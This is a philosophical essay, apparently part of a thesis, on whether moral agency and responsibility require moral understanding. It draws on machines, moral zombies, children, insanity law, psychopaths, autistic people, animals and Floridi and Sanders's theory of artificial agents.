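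Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several explanations of what is wrong with relying on other people's word for moral beliefs. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or no way to pass it on by telling. It may be that people ought to use their own moral understanding, or that relying on others damages their character. Hills's own view is that Eleanor, who believes eating meat is wrong because she was told so, fails to understand why it is wrong. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that such a person may not realise that eating chicken is wrong too. He also reports that Andreas Mogensen thinks moral deference makes people inauthentic, because the beliefs they live by do not express who they are, and that Sarah McGrath thinks the problem is the difficulty of telling who has better moral judgement than oneself.

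McGrath's worry disappears if the adviser is perfect. Suppose a man always does what an infallible adviser tells him through an earpiece. He returns lost wallets, visits his sick aunt and never says anything cruel, but he has no idea why the adviser recommends any of this. Most people would probably admire the adviser more than him. Still, he deserves some credit for choosing a good adviser and for listening when that requires a sacrifice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) concedes that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on. A man who can never tell when he is being tactless should probably ask his wife, even if he doesn't understand her reasons.

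He could be a moral agent even if he doesn't deserve much credit. If he took out the earpiece to cheat his brother, people would blame him, because he can understand what cheating does to someone even though he usually leaves the thinking to his adviser. To test whether moral agency requires the capacity to understand, we need to imagine a being that can only defer.

Gudmunsen describes a machine he calls the Moral Decision Machine. Its designers collect records of human moral decisions from hundreds of years, with the physical facts surrounding each one. When the machine faces a decision, it searches for a record of a relevantly identical situation and does exactly what the person in the record did. In a hostage negotiation, for example, it takes account of the number of hostages, the entrances to the building and the history of the hostage-taker, then copies a negotiator who once faced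 the same circumstances.

Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds adequately to moral reasons, because its actions respond to them as well as the actions of the people it copies do. He still thinks it probably cannot be responsible, because it depends entirely on other people's judgement and so lacks autonomy. Because it responds to moral reasons, he does not think it lacks moral understanding. But this assumes that whatever responds to reasons also understands them, which is the point in dispute. He also grants elsewhere that the machine may be unable to identify or understand the reasons it acts on.

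Gudmunsen's own example gives some grounds for doubt. The machine first copies a cautious negotiator. When the hostage-taker refuses to surrender, it finds a new record and copies an aggressive negotiator who wants to storm the building immediately. Gudmunsen considers this erratic but not incompetent. Human negotiators change tactics too, but one who understood why she had been patient would need a reason to think patience was no longer worth it, whereas the machine only has to match a different record.

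The machine also has to decide which situations are relevantly identical. No two sieges are the same in every detail, so something must determine that the number of entrances matters and the colour of the doors does not. Gudmunsen suggests that the designers adjust how close a match has to be until most people agree that the machine has accounted for all the relevant differences. In that case, much of the contextual understanding belongs to the designers.

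Suppose one of the records comes from a negotiator who let a hostage die because he disliked her. If the machine copied him, it could not recognize that he was a bad example, and people would blame whoever put the record into the machine or failed to take it out. A police officer who was ordered to do the same thing and obeyed would be to blame, because he could have seen what was wrong with the order. The machine's lack of autonomy may be part of the reason for this difference, as Gudmunsen thinks, but its inability to tell a good example from a bad one seems at least as important. So a responsible being probably needs some moral understanding of its own, even if it is as inarticulate as the nurse's.

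### Whether understanding requires feeling

Some philosophers think no being can understand why it is wrong to hurt people unless it can be hurt itself. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly like human moral agents but have no experiences. They give to charity, insult people and cry at films, but feel no pleasure, pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms resemble them in some respects. Her argument against counting either as a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

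1. Moral agents must be able to be morally responsible, which requires acting for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, a being has to understand what it means to harm or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, they are not moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping without knowing what aching arms feel like. Véliz thinks the robot treats the person's struggle only as an instruction, not as a reason.

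The third premise is the weakest. Véliz accepts that people can sympathise with pain they have never felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. Such a person relies on what she sees, what mothers tell her and what she can imagine. If these can teach someone who has only stubbed her toe about the pain of childbirth, Véliz needs to explain why they could teach nothing to a being that has never felt pain. She says that feeling gives people an "internal moral lab", in which they imagine hurting someone and flinch. This is a plausible account of how people usually avoid doing harm, but it doesn't show that there is no other way.

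Véliz also follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that feelings must do so. Semler replies that philosophers in Hume's tradition now mostly define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. On this definition, a being could want other people to be well even if wanting this didn't feel like anything. A follower of Hume can therefore agree that moral agents need desires but deny that they need feelings.

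A critic could say that a zombie lacks nothing important if it responds to moral reasons and changes its behaviour when people criticise it. Véliz answers in part that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. This is a good reason to keep holding those people responsible, but it is not evidence about what an algorithm understands.

Semler argues that a being without consciousness could understand pain well enough to be a moral agent. She says such an agent has to know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks it could know all this through the third-person concept of pain that people already use to think about each other. Her other main premise is that moral understanding consists of abilities like the six that Hills lists, which are abilities to reason and to apply concepts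 to new cases. In her view, none of them requires feeling.

Several of Semler's examples are about people who understand experiences they have not had. A man can understand why it matters how his company treats women, and saying that he can't because he isn't a woman would excuse him too easily. People can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like. Conversely, having felt sad is not enough to understand what a depressed friend is going through. She cites Lidal Dror's argument that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how it felt.

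But everyone in these examples has felt something. The man at the company has presumably been humiliated, and the people who worry about octopuses have all been in pain. Even someone born unable to feel physical pain has been lonely or ashamed. So the examples show that moral understanding does not require any particular experience, which Véliz already accepts, but not that it is possible without any experience. This gap is the weakest point in Semler's argument. She admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents must explain what a small amount of feeling would add.

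People who think moral understanding requires having felt pain could say that the feeling completes the explanation of why burning people is wrong. A zombie, which feels nothing, can explain that burns hurt and that people want pain to stop. Asked why that counts against burning them, it can only repeat that people hate pain. A woman who has burned her own hand seems to know something more, but if she tries to put it into words, she will probably say much the same as the zombie.

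If moral understanding consists only of the abilities Hills describes, the zombie could have as much of it as the woman. If it also includes knowing from one's own experience why pain is worth stopping, the zombie lacks part of it, and Véliz would have to show that responsibility requires that part.

The claim that contextual understanding requires feeling is harder to defend. A being has to know how people respond to things to see that a child's burn matters more than a stranger's grazed elbow, or that a joke about divorce will hurt one guest and amuse another. It could learn much of this by watching and listening. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems quickly, and that a being without feelings might have to pay closer attention to other signs.

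Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. On Watson's view, blaming someone is partly addressing a demand to him. This gives some support to holding the zombie responsible, since it can follow the complaint and answer it. But Véliz thinks that punishing a robot that feels and values nothing by locking it up would only be for show, because losing its freedom would not be bad for it.

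## Children, psychopaths, autistic people and animals as test cases

Moral zombies are imaginary, so nobody can check what one would understand. Some real beings, however, also seem to have one part of the understanding that moral agency might require and lack another. If people rightly hold someone responsible even though she lacks a certain ability, moral agency does not require that ability. Showing that an ability is necessary is harder, because a being that lacks it may be exempt for some other reason. For example, a two-year-old who throws a toy at the baby does not foresee the bruise, but he also has almost no control over his temper, and either could explain why he is exempt.

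### Children

Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children's moral thinking develops, believed that young children see all rules as much the same. Kohlberg thought that a child under six considers an act wrong if people usually get punished for it. In the 1970s his student Elliot Turiel began testing this by asking children about acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. He asked whether the act would still be wrong at another school, or if the teacher allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, by their fourth birthday most children answer much as adults do. They say that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them, but that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts.

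Philosophers dispute whether these answers count as moral judgements. But Semler suggests that having moral concepts involves at least being able to tell moral rules from conventional ones, and most four-year-olds can do this with playground examples.

A four-year-old is not fully responsible for what he does, partly because he cannot foresee many of the consequences. A boy who knows it is wrong to hurt his sister may shut her in an old freezer during hide-and-seek because he does not know that the air will run out. Older children can also fail to foresee harm. In 2000 two English boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to go out on the concrete, but it spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. A court convicted them of arson because any reasonable adult would have seen the risk, but in 2003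 the House of Lords quashed the convictions because the boys had not seen it themselves.

The traditional legal test for children is about moral knowledge. Under English common law, a child under seven could not commit a crime. Courts presumed that a child from seven to fourteen was *doli incapax*, or incapable of crime. The prosecution could rebut this by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. England later raised the minimum age to ten and abolished the presumption in 1998, but Australian courts still apply a version of it.

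A 1995 case shows how hard the presumption could be to rebut. Police found a 12-year-old boy holding the handlebars of a motorbike while his friend tried to force the padlock with a crowbar, and the boy ran away. The House of Lords decided that running away did not prove he knew he was doing something seriously wrong, since children also run away when they have only been naughty. However terrible the act was, the prosecution also needed other evidence, such as what the child had told the police or what his teachers said about his understanding.

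The presumption applied to each act separately, so a boy might know that stabbing someone is seriously wrong but not know that handling stolen goods is. This fits the way children learn, because they come to understand different kinds of harm at different ages and can be responsible for some before others.

### Insanity and the M'Naghten rule

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed Edward Drummond, the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. M'Naghten had delusions that the governing party was persecuting him, and the jury acquitted him. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. They answered that a defendant is not responsible if a disease of the mind left him unable to know "the nature and quality of the act" or to know that it was wrong. Courts in England and many American states still use versions of this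 rule.

The part about the nature of the act largely matches consequence awareness. In a standard example, a man cuts a woman's throat under the delusion that he is slicing a loaf of bread. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen imagined a man who cuts off a sleeper's head because he thinks it would be fun to watch the sleeper look for it when he wakes up. This man knows he is cutting off a head, but he doesn't understand that this will kill the sleeper.

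The part about wrongness matches moral understanding less closely, because it depends on what "wrong" means. In the English case of Windle, decided in 1952, a man had given his suicidal wife a fatal dose of aspirin and told the police he supposed he would hang for it. The court held that he was not legally insane, because he knew his act was against the law. In the same year the High Court of Australia held that, to count as legally sane, a defendant must be able to see that his act is wrong by the standards of ordinary people. The Australian version is closer to moral understanding, but neither version requires the defendant to understand *why* the act is wrong.

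Either kind of ignorance is enough for a defence, so under this rule a responsible person must be capable of both kinds of knowledge. But the ignorance counts only if it comes from a disease of the mind. Like Aristotle, the judges did not accept bad principles as an excuse for a sane man.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt. Someone with these traits usually knows what his acts will do to other people, so he passes the first part of the M'Naghten rule. It is much less clear whether he understands that his acts are morally wrong.

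The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 by giving Turiel's task to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) lists the eight stories he used. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, takes someone's bag, or smashes the school piano. In the other four, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. Blair asked the prisoners whether the act was OK, how bad it was on a scale from 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anyone could do it.

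The other prisoners distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, as most adults do. The psychopaths treated both alike and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. But as Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. They did not say that hitting would be fine with the teacher's permission.

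This is a strange mistake for someone who thinks moral rules are mere conventions. Blair's explanation was that the prisoners wanted to seem reformed so they would get out sooner, in which case they may have known the difference and hidden it. Other philosophers have suggested that the answers could equally show that psychopaths see all rules as moral.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed the incentive to call everything wrong by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, then asking which ones. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some of the individual traits that make up psychopathy did.

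The two studies may disagree partly because Blair had only ten psychopaths, so a few unusual prisoners could have changed his result. The tasks also differed. Levy notes that telling people how many acts belong in each group, as the later study did, makes sorting them easier, and that Blair asked for the prisoners' own opinions, whereas the later study asked what normal people would think. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning them herself. On this reading, Aharoni and colleagues showed that psychopaths know how other people use moral language, but not that they hold the moral beliefs it expresses.

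Later evidence is mixed but suggests that any difference is small. Dolan and Fullam gave Blair's stories to 115 teenage offenders. Under the normal rules, those with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the others did. When the teacher allowed the acts, they did so less well than the boys with medium scores. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some people said what they found acceptable in moral dilemmas and others said what they thought society would accept. The results suggested that psychopathy is related to both.

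Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret, because willingness to kill one person to save five was counted as unusual moral judgement. Many utilitarian philosophers would make the same choice, and this is not usually taken to mean that they fail to understand morality.

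### Exempt, or just bad?

In earlier work, Levy argued that psychopaths should be exempt from moral responsibility, and Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett reached a similar conclusion. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. To deserve blame for a moral wrong, a person must be able to see that it is more than a breach of the rules.
2. Psychopaths cannot see this. To them, robbing someone is wrong only in the way that double-parking is.
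3. Therefore, psychopaths do not deserve blame for moral wrongs.

The second premise relies heavily on Blair's small study, and the test he used, Turiel's task, also has problems. David Shoemaker cites an experiment in which ordinary children no longer distinguished moral from conventional wrongs once the examples seemed equally serious to them. If that finding is right, Turiel's task may partly measure how bad people think an act is.

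Heidi Maibom, Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols challenge the first premise. People blame those who break conventional rules, so a psychopath who knows that robbery is against the rules should deserve at least some blame for it. Levy describes the reply that most conventions matter because other people rely on them. Someone who jumps a queue, for example, wastes the time of those behind him. On this view, a psychopath who cannot see why that matters deserves only as much blame as someone who wears the wrong shoes to a wedding.

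Those who call psychopaths bad moral agents think psychopaths understand morality but do not care about it. On this view, a psychopathic fraudster resembles Dishaw's ruthless hedge fund manager, who could explain why his plan was wrong but did not treat its wrongness as a reason against it. If blame depends on the regard a person shows for others, the fraudster's indifference is a reason to blame him more.

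Levy replies that to show contempt for someone *as a person*, one must understand what makes persons valuable. He thinks psychopaths cannot fully understand this, because they have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. They can intend harm, but only the sort that someone might intend towards an animal. He concludes that they deserve much less blame than other offenders, even if they know what morality requires.

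This is hard to apply to a man who persuades a widow to hand over her savings. To deceive her, he has to know that she is saving for her old age and worries about becoming a burden to her children. Levy could say that the man uses these facts without seeing why her future matters. But then the man's problem looks much like not caring, and he seems to understand enough to follow her complaint when she finds out.

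Both sides have usually assumed that psychopaths lack empathy, which Levy called uncontroversial in 2014. But Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* quotes a later review of 66 studies that found little evidence that people with high scores on the standard psychopathy checklist lack empathy. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes further in Rorotoko's *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), an article about a book of the same name, arguing that claims about psychopaths' dangerousness, untreatability, lack of empathy and moral impairment have all failed sustained testing.

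If this is right, real psychopaths are a poor test of whether moral agency requires moral understanding, because most of them may have that understanding. The psychopath in Levy's argument, who cannot see why suffering matters, is still a useful thought experiment. But anyone who wants to exempt a particular offender would have to show that he cannot see this either, and a high score on a psychopathy checklist does not show that.

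### Autistic people and reading others

In 2002 Kennett used autism to argue that moral agency does not require empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, and she took this to mean that they lack empathy. But many are conscientious and care a great deal about treating people fairly. Kennett concluded that a moral agent instead needs a concern to find out what there is reason to do, and to do it. Someone with this concern can work out how to treat others without sensing how they feel.

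Elisa Aaltola replies that Kennett fails to distinguish two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone feels, and affective empathy is feeling something of it oneself. As Semler summarises the argument, autistic people have less cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, while psychopaths are the other way round. Aaltola concludes that affective empathy is the kind a moral agent needs.

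Semler objects that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, she argues, this could be because they are bad at governing themselves, not because they lack affective empathy. The review of empathy studies also undermines Aaltola's contrast, since it found little sign that psychopaths lack empathy.

Earlier studies of autistic people may have mistaken the effects of alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings, for those of autism. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty others. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured people's brain activity while someone close to them was in pain, and found that a weaker response was associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself.

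The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people struggle to understand each other, which he called the "double empathy problem", and that researchers had counted only the autistic person's difficulty as a deficit. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass on a story in chains of eight. Autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study in 2025, with 311 people, again found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic chains, but mixed chains did not do significantly worse.

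So Kennett was wrong to treat autistic people as an example of moral agents without empathy, but a narrower version of her argument still holds. Suppose an autistic woman is misled by a colleague's polite smile and jokes about redundancies, not realising that he has just lost his job. She may have an excuse for upsetting him, but she is not exempt from responsibility. If someone tells her, she can see at once why the joke hurt, apologise, and ask him next time instead of relying on his expression. Someone who has just moved from another country might do the same.

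Moral agents therefore don't need to read other people quickly or by instinct. They can also find out what matters in a situation by asking, listening to explanations or remembering what happened last time. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, including children who failed tests of whether they understood that others can have false beliefs. But the woman does need to be able to see what her colleague's news has to do with her joke.

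### Animals that act for moral reasons

In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. People now think this was absurd, even if they believe that pigs are intelligent. But some animals behave as if they cared about others. In an experiment from 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling either of two chains, but one chain also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most avoided that chain. After seeing the other monkey get a shock, one monkey stopped pulling either chain for twelve days and went hungry.

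In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that such an animal may be acting for a moral reason. He calls a being a *moral subject* if moral reasons at least sometimes motivate it, and a *moral agent* if it is also responsible for what it does. On his view, some animals are moral subjects but not moral agents. The monkey could be a moral subject if another monkey's suffering upset it and it acted to prevent that suffering. It would not need the concept of suffering or the belief that shocking others is wrong.

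The experiment does not rule out that the monkey merely found the screaming unpleasant and wanted it to stop. But the same doubt arises about people, since someone who helps a crying child may also want the crying to stop. Rowlands thinks what matters is whether the emotion is about the other's suffering. That is very hard to establish in a monkey, but it does not seem impossible.

Other critics say that a being cannot act for moral reasons unless it can reflect on its feelings and ask whether to act on them, because otherwise its feelings control it. Rowlands replies that reflection does not explain control. If a person's feelings can control her, so can her thoughts about those feelings, and she would need further thoughts to control those. He illustrates his view with a character based on Prince Myshkin, from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who is happy when others are happy, sad when they suffer,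 and helps them without examining his motives. It would be odd to say that Myshkin's kindness has nothing to do with morality.

Rowlands is probably right that reflection does not create control out of nothing, but it does let people correct their feelings. A dog that hates to see its owner's daughter in pain might bite a nurse who gives the girl an injection. The girl's pain is a real reason to stop what is hurting her, so the dog may be responding to a moral reason. But the dog cannot know that the injection will prevent a much worse illness, and nobody could explain this to it. The owner could train it not to bite nurses, but this would not help it understand the next case, such as a dentist pulling a tooth.

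The dog has sympathy and some foresight, since it expects the nurse to let go if it bites her. But it cannot see how one fact changes the importance of another. It also lacks moral concepts, so it is not even one of Semler's deontic agents, which can do wrong without deserving blame. Rowlands's moral subjects are a broader group, and they show that acting for a moral reason may require very little understanding, but being responsible for the act requires more.

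### Where to draw the line

The cases most strongly support the claim that responsibility requires awareness of consequences. The boy with the freezer had moral concepts, and Stephen's madman had normal control over his hands, but neither grasped what he was about to do. The dog also supports the claim that responsibility requires understanding context, but it lacks so much else that it cannot settle the question alone. It is less certain that responsibility requires moral understanding, because psychopaths, who once seemed the best test, may well have that understanding. Young children and people with severe delusions still give some reason to think that responsibility requires it.

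These abilities develop gradually. An English court can convict a child of arson from her tenth birthday, although she does not suddenly become able to foresee a fire that day. Courts need a fixed age because they have to reach a verdict, and examining every child's understanding from scratch would be costly. Parents do not have this problem, so they can blame a seven-year-old a little for lying, a lot for hitting the baby, and not at all for breaking a boiler when he could not have understood how it worked.

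Even courts sometimes recognise degrees of responsibility. In England, a killer whose mental condition substantially impaired his ability to understand his conduct, form a rational judgement or control himself may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. Doctors described Patrick Byrne, who had strangled a young woman, as a sexual psychopath. In 1960 the Court of Criminal Appeal accepted that he found his urges very hard to resist and allowed him this defence, but it left his life sentence in place.

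## Floridi and Sanders's account of moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a moral agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so a piece of software can be one. They use "moral agent" in a wider sense, for any agent that can do moral good or evil. Such an agent can have much less than a dog that bites a nurse, which is not responsible for the bite but has feelings and some foresight. They call this "mind-less morality".

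Three years earlier, in *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders had asked how to classify the harm that software does. Philosophers traditionally distinguish the moral evil that people cause, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. Floridi and Sanders thought that programs acting by themselves had produced new cases that did not fit neatly into either group.

Floridi (2014) restates the theory in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* and adds to its motivation. Environmental ethics has greatly enlarged the class of moral patients, but most philosophers still think that only people, and groups of people such as companies, can be moral agents. Floridi thinks this has left individual people responsible for more and more. He also wants to account for good and evil that result from many agents interacting rather than from any single agent.

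### Levels of abstraction

Floridi imagines overhearing three people discuss something without naming it. Anne, a collector, mentions that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes tinkering, has noticed that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, points out that it holds its value but spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, but each describes a different set of its features.

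Floridi calls such features observables. An *observable* is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of what it represents. The number of previous owners, for example, can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *level of abstraction* is a finite set of one or more observables. If Delia is thinking of buying the car and looks at everything Anne and Ben mention, her level includes both of theirs, and Floridi calls it lower, or more concrete, than theirs.

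Floridi thinks some words, such as "agent" and "intelligent", have no useful definition until someone has chosen a level of abstraction. Alan Turing chose one for intelligence instead of trying to define the word. He let a judge observe only a typed conversation and asked what a machine would have to do in it to count as intelligent. Floridi denies that all descriptions are therefore equally good, because some levels are more informative or fit the data better. For example, observing only a car's colour is a poor way to judge whether it will start.

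A system's *state* is the values of all its observables at a given moment, and a *transition* is a change from one state to another. An external transition takes input from the environment or produces output, and an internal one does neither. Whether a transition is external or internal depends on what one can observe. If someone can see a car's speedometer but not its pedals, the car appears to speed up by itself.

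Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent, at a given level, if it meets three criteria there:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

These requirements are modest. A kitchen timer is autonomous in this sense because it counts down without anyone touching it. A hospital thermostat that turns up the heating when patients get cold is interactive, but not autonomous or adaptable. It would become an agent if it could also act unprompted and revise its own rules for when to heat the ward. Even a rock, which does nothing in thirty seconds of video, might be interactive to someone who could observe it long enough to see the weather wear it away. One can apply the criteria without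 knowing whether any of these things has beliefs or desires.

### A machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 the computer scientist Donald Michie described Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Floridi uses it to show that the same machine can be an agent at one level of abstraction but not at another.

Menace plays first. It has a matchbox for each of the 300 or so positions it may face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To choose a move, someone finds the box for the current position and picks a bead at random. After the game, they adjust each box they used. If Menace lost, they leave out the bead they picked. If the game was a draw, they put the bead back with another of the same colour, and if Menace won, they put it back with three more. The beads for bad moves gradually run out, and after enough games Menace never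 loses.

Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for a corner, a side and the centre. Menace then has a 33% chance of starting in a corner. If it does so and wins, seven of the fifteen beads are now corner beads, so the chance rises to 47%. To someone who watches a long series of games, Menace's rule for picking moves seems to be changing, but someone who can look inside the boxes will see that Menace still draws a bead at random and that only the number of beads has changed.

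Floridi therefore classifies Menace as follows:

| What one can observe | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The boxes, beads and instructions as well | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Floridi and Sanders think that most modern software suits a level of abstraction that includes what a program does over time but not its code, because users can see the first but not the second. A mail filter that learns which messages its owner wants is an agent at the level of abstraction where the owner sees only which messages go in and which come out.

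### H and W

Floridi moves from agents to moral agents by imagining a hospital ward watched through a security camera. Two figures on the screen, H and W, record facts about a patient's health and decide for themselves whether to change the temperature of the room. They also revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient, whereas W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the viewer cannot tell which is which.

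Floridi calls an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil.
2. H and W are both agents, because both are interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
3. Killing a patient and curing her are actions of this kind.
4. Therefore, H and W are both moral agents, and one of them is a machine.

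Nobody can tell which is the machine, but this does little to support the conclusion. A shop's camera might show two customers leaving with scarves they have not paid for, one a thief and the other someone who forgot she was wearing hers. Nobody watching could tell them apart, yet there is an important difference between them. Floridi can reply that both took a scarf, and that the difference affects only whether they deserve blame. But this reply relies on the first premise, which anyone who thinks that a moral agent must be able to deserve blame will reject.

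### Goals, intentions and freedom

Critics might say that the camera misses whatever makes the human a moral agent. Floridi discusses four things it might miss: goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility.

Floridi and Sanders think goals do not distinguish humans from machines, because machines can also behave in goal-directed ways. If such behaviour were added to the list of observables, H and W would both still qualify. Floridi and Sanders leave it out because they also want to apply the theory to groups and institutions, and think that requiring goals would make their part in morality harder to understand.

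Floridi calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition" for moral agency. When an agent kills a patient, nobody can look into its mind to check whether it meant to, so he prefers to rely on what an observer can see. He thinks the question of intent arises only later, when people ask whether the agent was responsible.

People cannot see intentions, but they routinely infer them from what others say and do. Windle's remark that he would hang, for example, was good evidence that he knew his act was illegal. So the difficulty of observing intentions does not show that they are irrelevant to moral agency. Floridi adds that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could regard people as moral agents even if they had no thoughts or feelings, because they would still make others better or worse off. But floods also make people worse off, and consequentialists do not call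 floods moral agents. Floridi would need the three criteria to explain the difference.

On freedom, Floridi argues that artificial agents are not fully determined by their input and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. Menace has this sort of freedom, since the next bead out of the box might have been a different colour. Most people who think that moral agents must be free mean more than this. A random draw gives Menace several possible moves, but no reason to prefer one to another. Floridi answers that he needs no stronger kind of freedom to identify the source of an action, and that he would rather stay out of the debate about determinism.

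### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi takes the objection about responsibility more seriously than the others. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, and remarks that nobody scolds the apps on their phone. But he denies that moral evaluation is only about who deserves praise or blame.

Floridi separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source. To be *responsible* as well, the agent must have the right intentional states. This is an unusual sense of "accountable". Himma considers accountability central to the meaning of "moral agency" and thinks it makes sense only for conscious beings, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to someone who can feel things like pride and shame. In Floridi's sense, a mail filter that loses an important message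 is accountable for losing it, although it feels nothing.

Floridi gives three examples of accountability without responsibility. Parents tell small children that what they did was good or bad before the children are old enough to be responsible for it. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, and people are grateful to them, but to the dogs the search is a game. Oedipus, in Greek legend, does all he can to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but does both. Floridi thinks Oedipus is still the source of these evils, though he is not responsible for them.

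The example of Oedipus helps Floridi less than it seems to. Oedipus did not know who his father was, so he has an excuse, but he is a normal adult who can answer for most of what he does. His case shows that a moral agent can do something terrible without being responsible for it, but not that a being that could never be responsible for anything can be a moral agent.

Small children and dogs are better examples, because they may be exempt from responsibility altogether. But parents call a toddler's behaviour bad partly to teach her to be responsible later, and there is no such reason to call a mail filter bad. The dog will not grow into a responsible adult, so it suits Floridi's purpose best. But it still has a mind, and someone who says the dog did a good thing by rescuing her may be thinking of its eagerness and courage. If an avalanche airbag had saved her instead, she might be just as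 relieved, but it would be odd to say the airbag had done a good deed.

Floridi and Sanders do not deny that responsibility requires understanding. Floridi ties responsibility to intentional states, so he could accept most of the argument from the epistemic condition and reject only its last premise, that moral agents are beings that can be responsible. He thinks that people still have a special responsibility for the artificial agents they create, and that philosophers need to understand this responsibility better.

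Floridi and Sanders also suggest that people can respond to an artificial agent that causes evil by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it without a backup. They compare these measures to the ways societies deal with human offenders, from mild disapproval to execution, and note that antivirus programs already offer users similar options for infected files. But they do not think such measures punish the software.

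If a town treats a flooding river and a faulty program in much the same way, calling only the program accountable seems to make no practical difference. Floridi's best answer is probably that an adaptable program can change after someone has fixed it. Higher banks will hold until the river rises further, but a mail filter may learn the same error again from next month's messages, so someone has to monitor it. This is a good reason to treat learning systems differently from rivers, though one could accept it without calling those systems moral agents.

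### Good and bad mail filters

Both H and W are moral agents, but only W did something good. To say when an agent is morally good, Floridi uses a *threshold function*, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People agree on a tolerance in advance, and the agent is good if the value never exceeds it. If the observables are o₁ to oₙ, the function is f and the tolerance is T, the agent is good as long as

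f(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ T at all times.

For the hospital thermostat, the function could measure the gap between the patients' actual well-being and what the staff want for them. Floridi also imagines a company that sells a computer game based on something like Menace. If the program keeps losing after it has had time to learn, players will get bored and the game may fail, so he counts the program as unethical if it takes more than an agreed number of games to become unbeatable. He admits that this example is a little contrived, but it shows that a threshold function can represent a commercial standard as easily as a moral one, and that someone has to decide which it represents.

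In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders counted a mail filter's action as bad if the filter misfiled even one message. Floridi later considered it more realistic to allow a small percentage of errors, since the filter is still learning. The percentage would have to cover a batch of messages, because otherwise a filter that misfiled its first message would have an error rate of 100% and could never count as good again.

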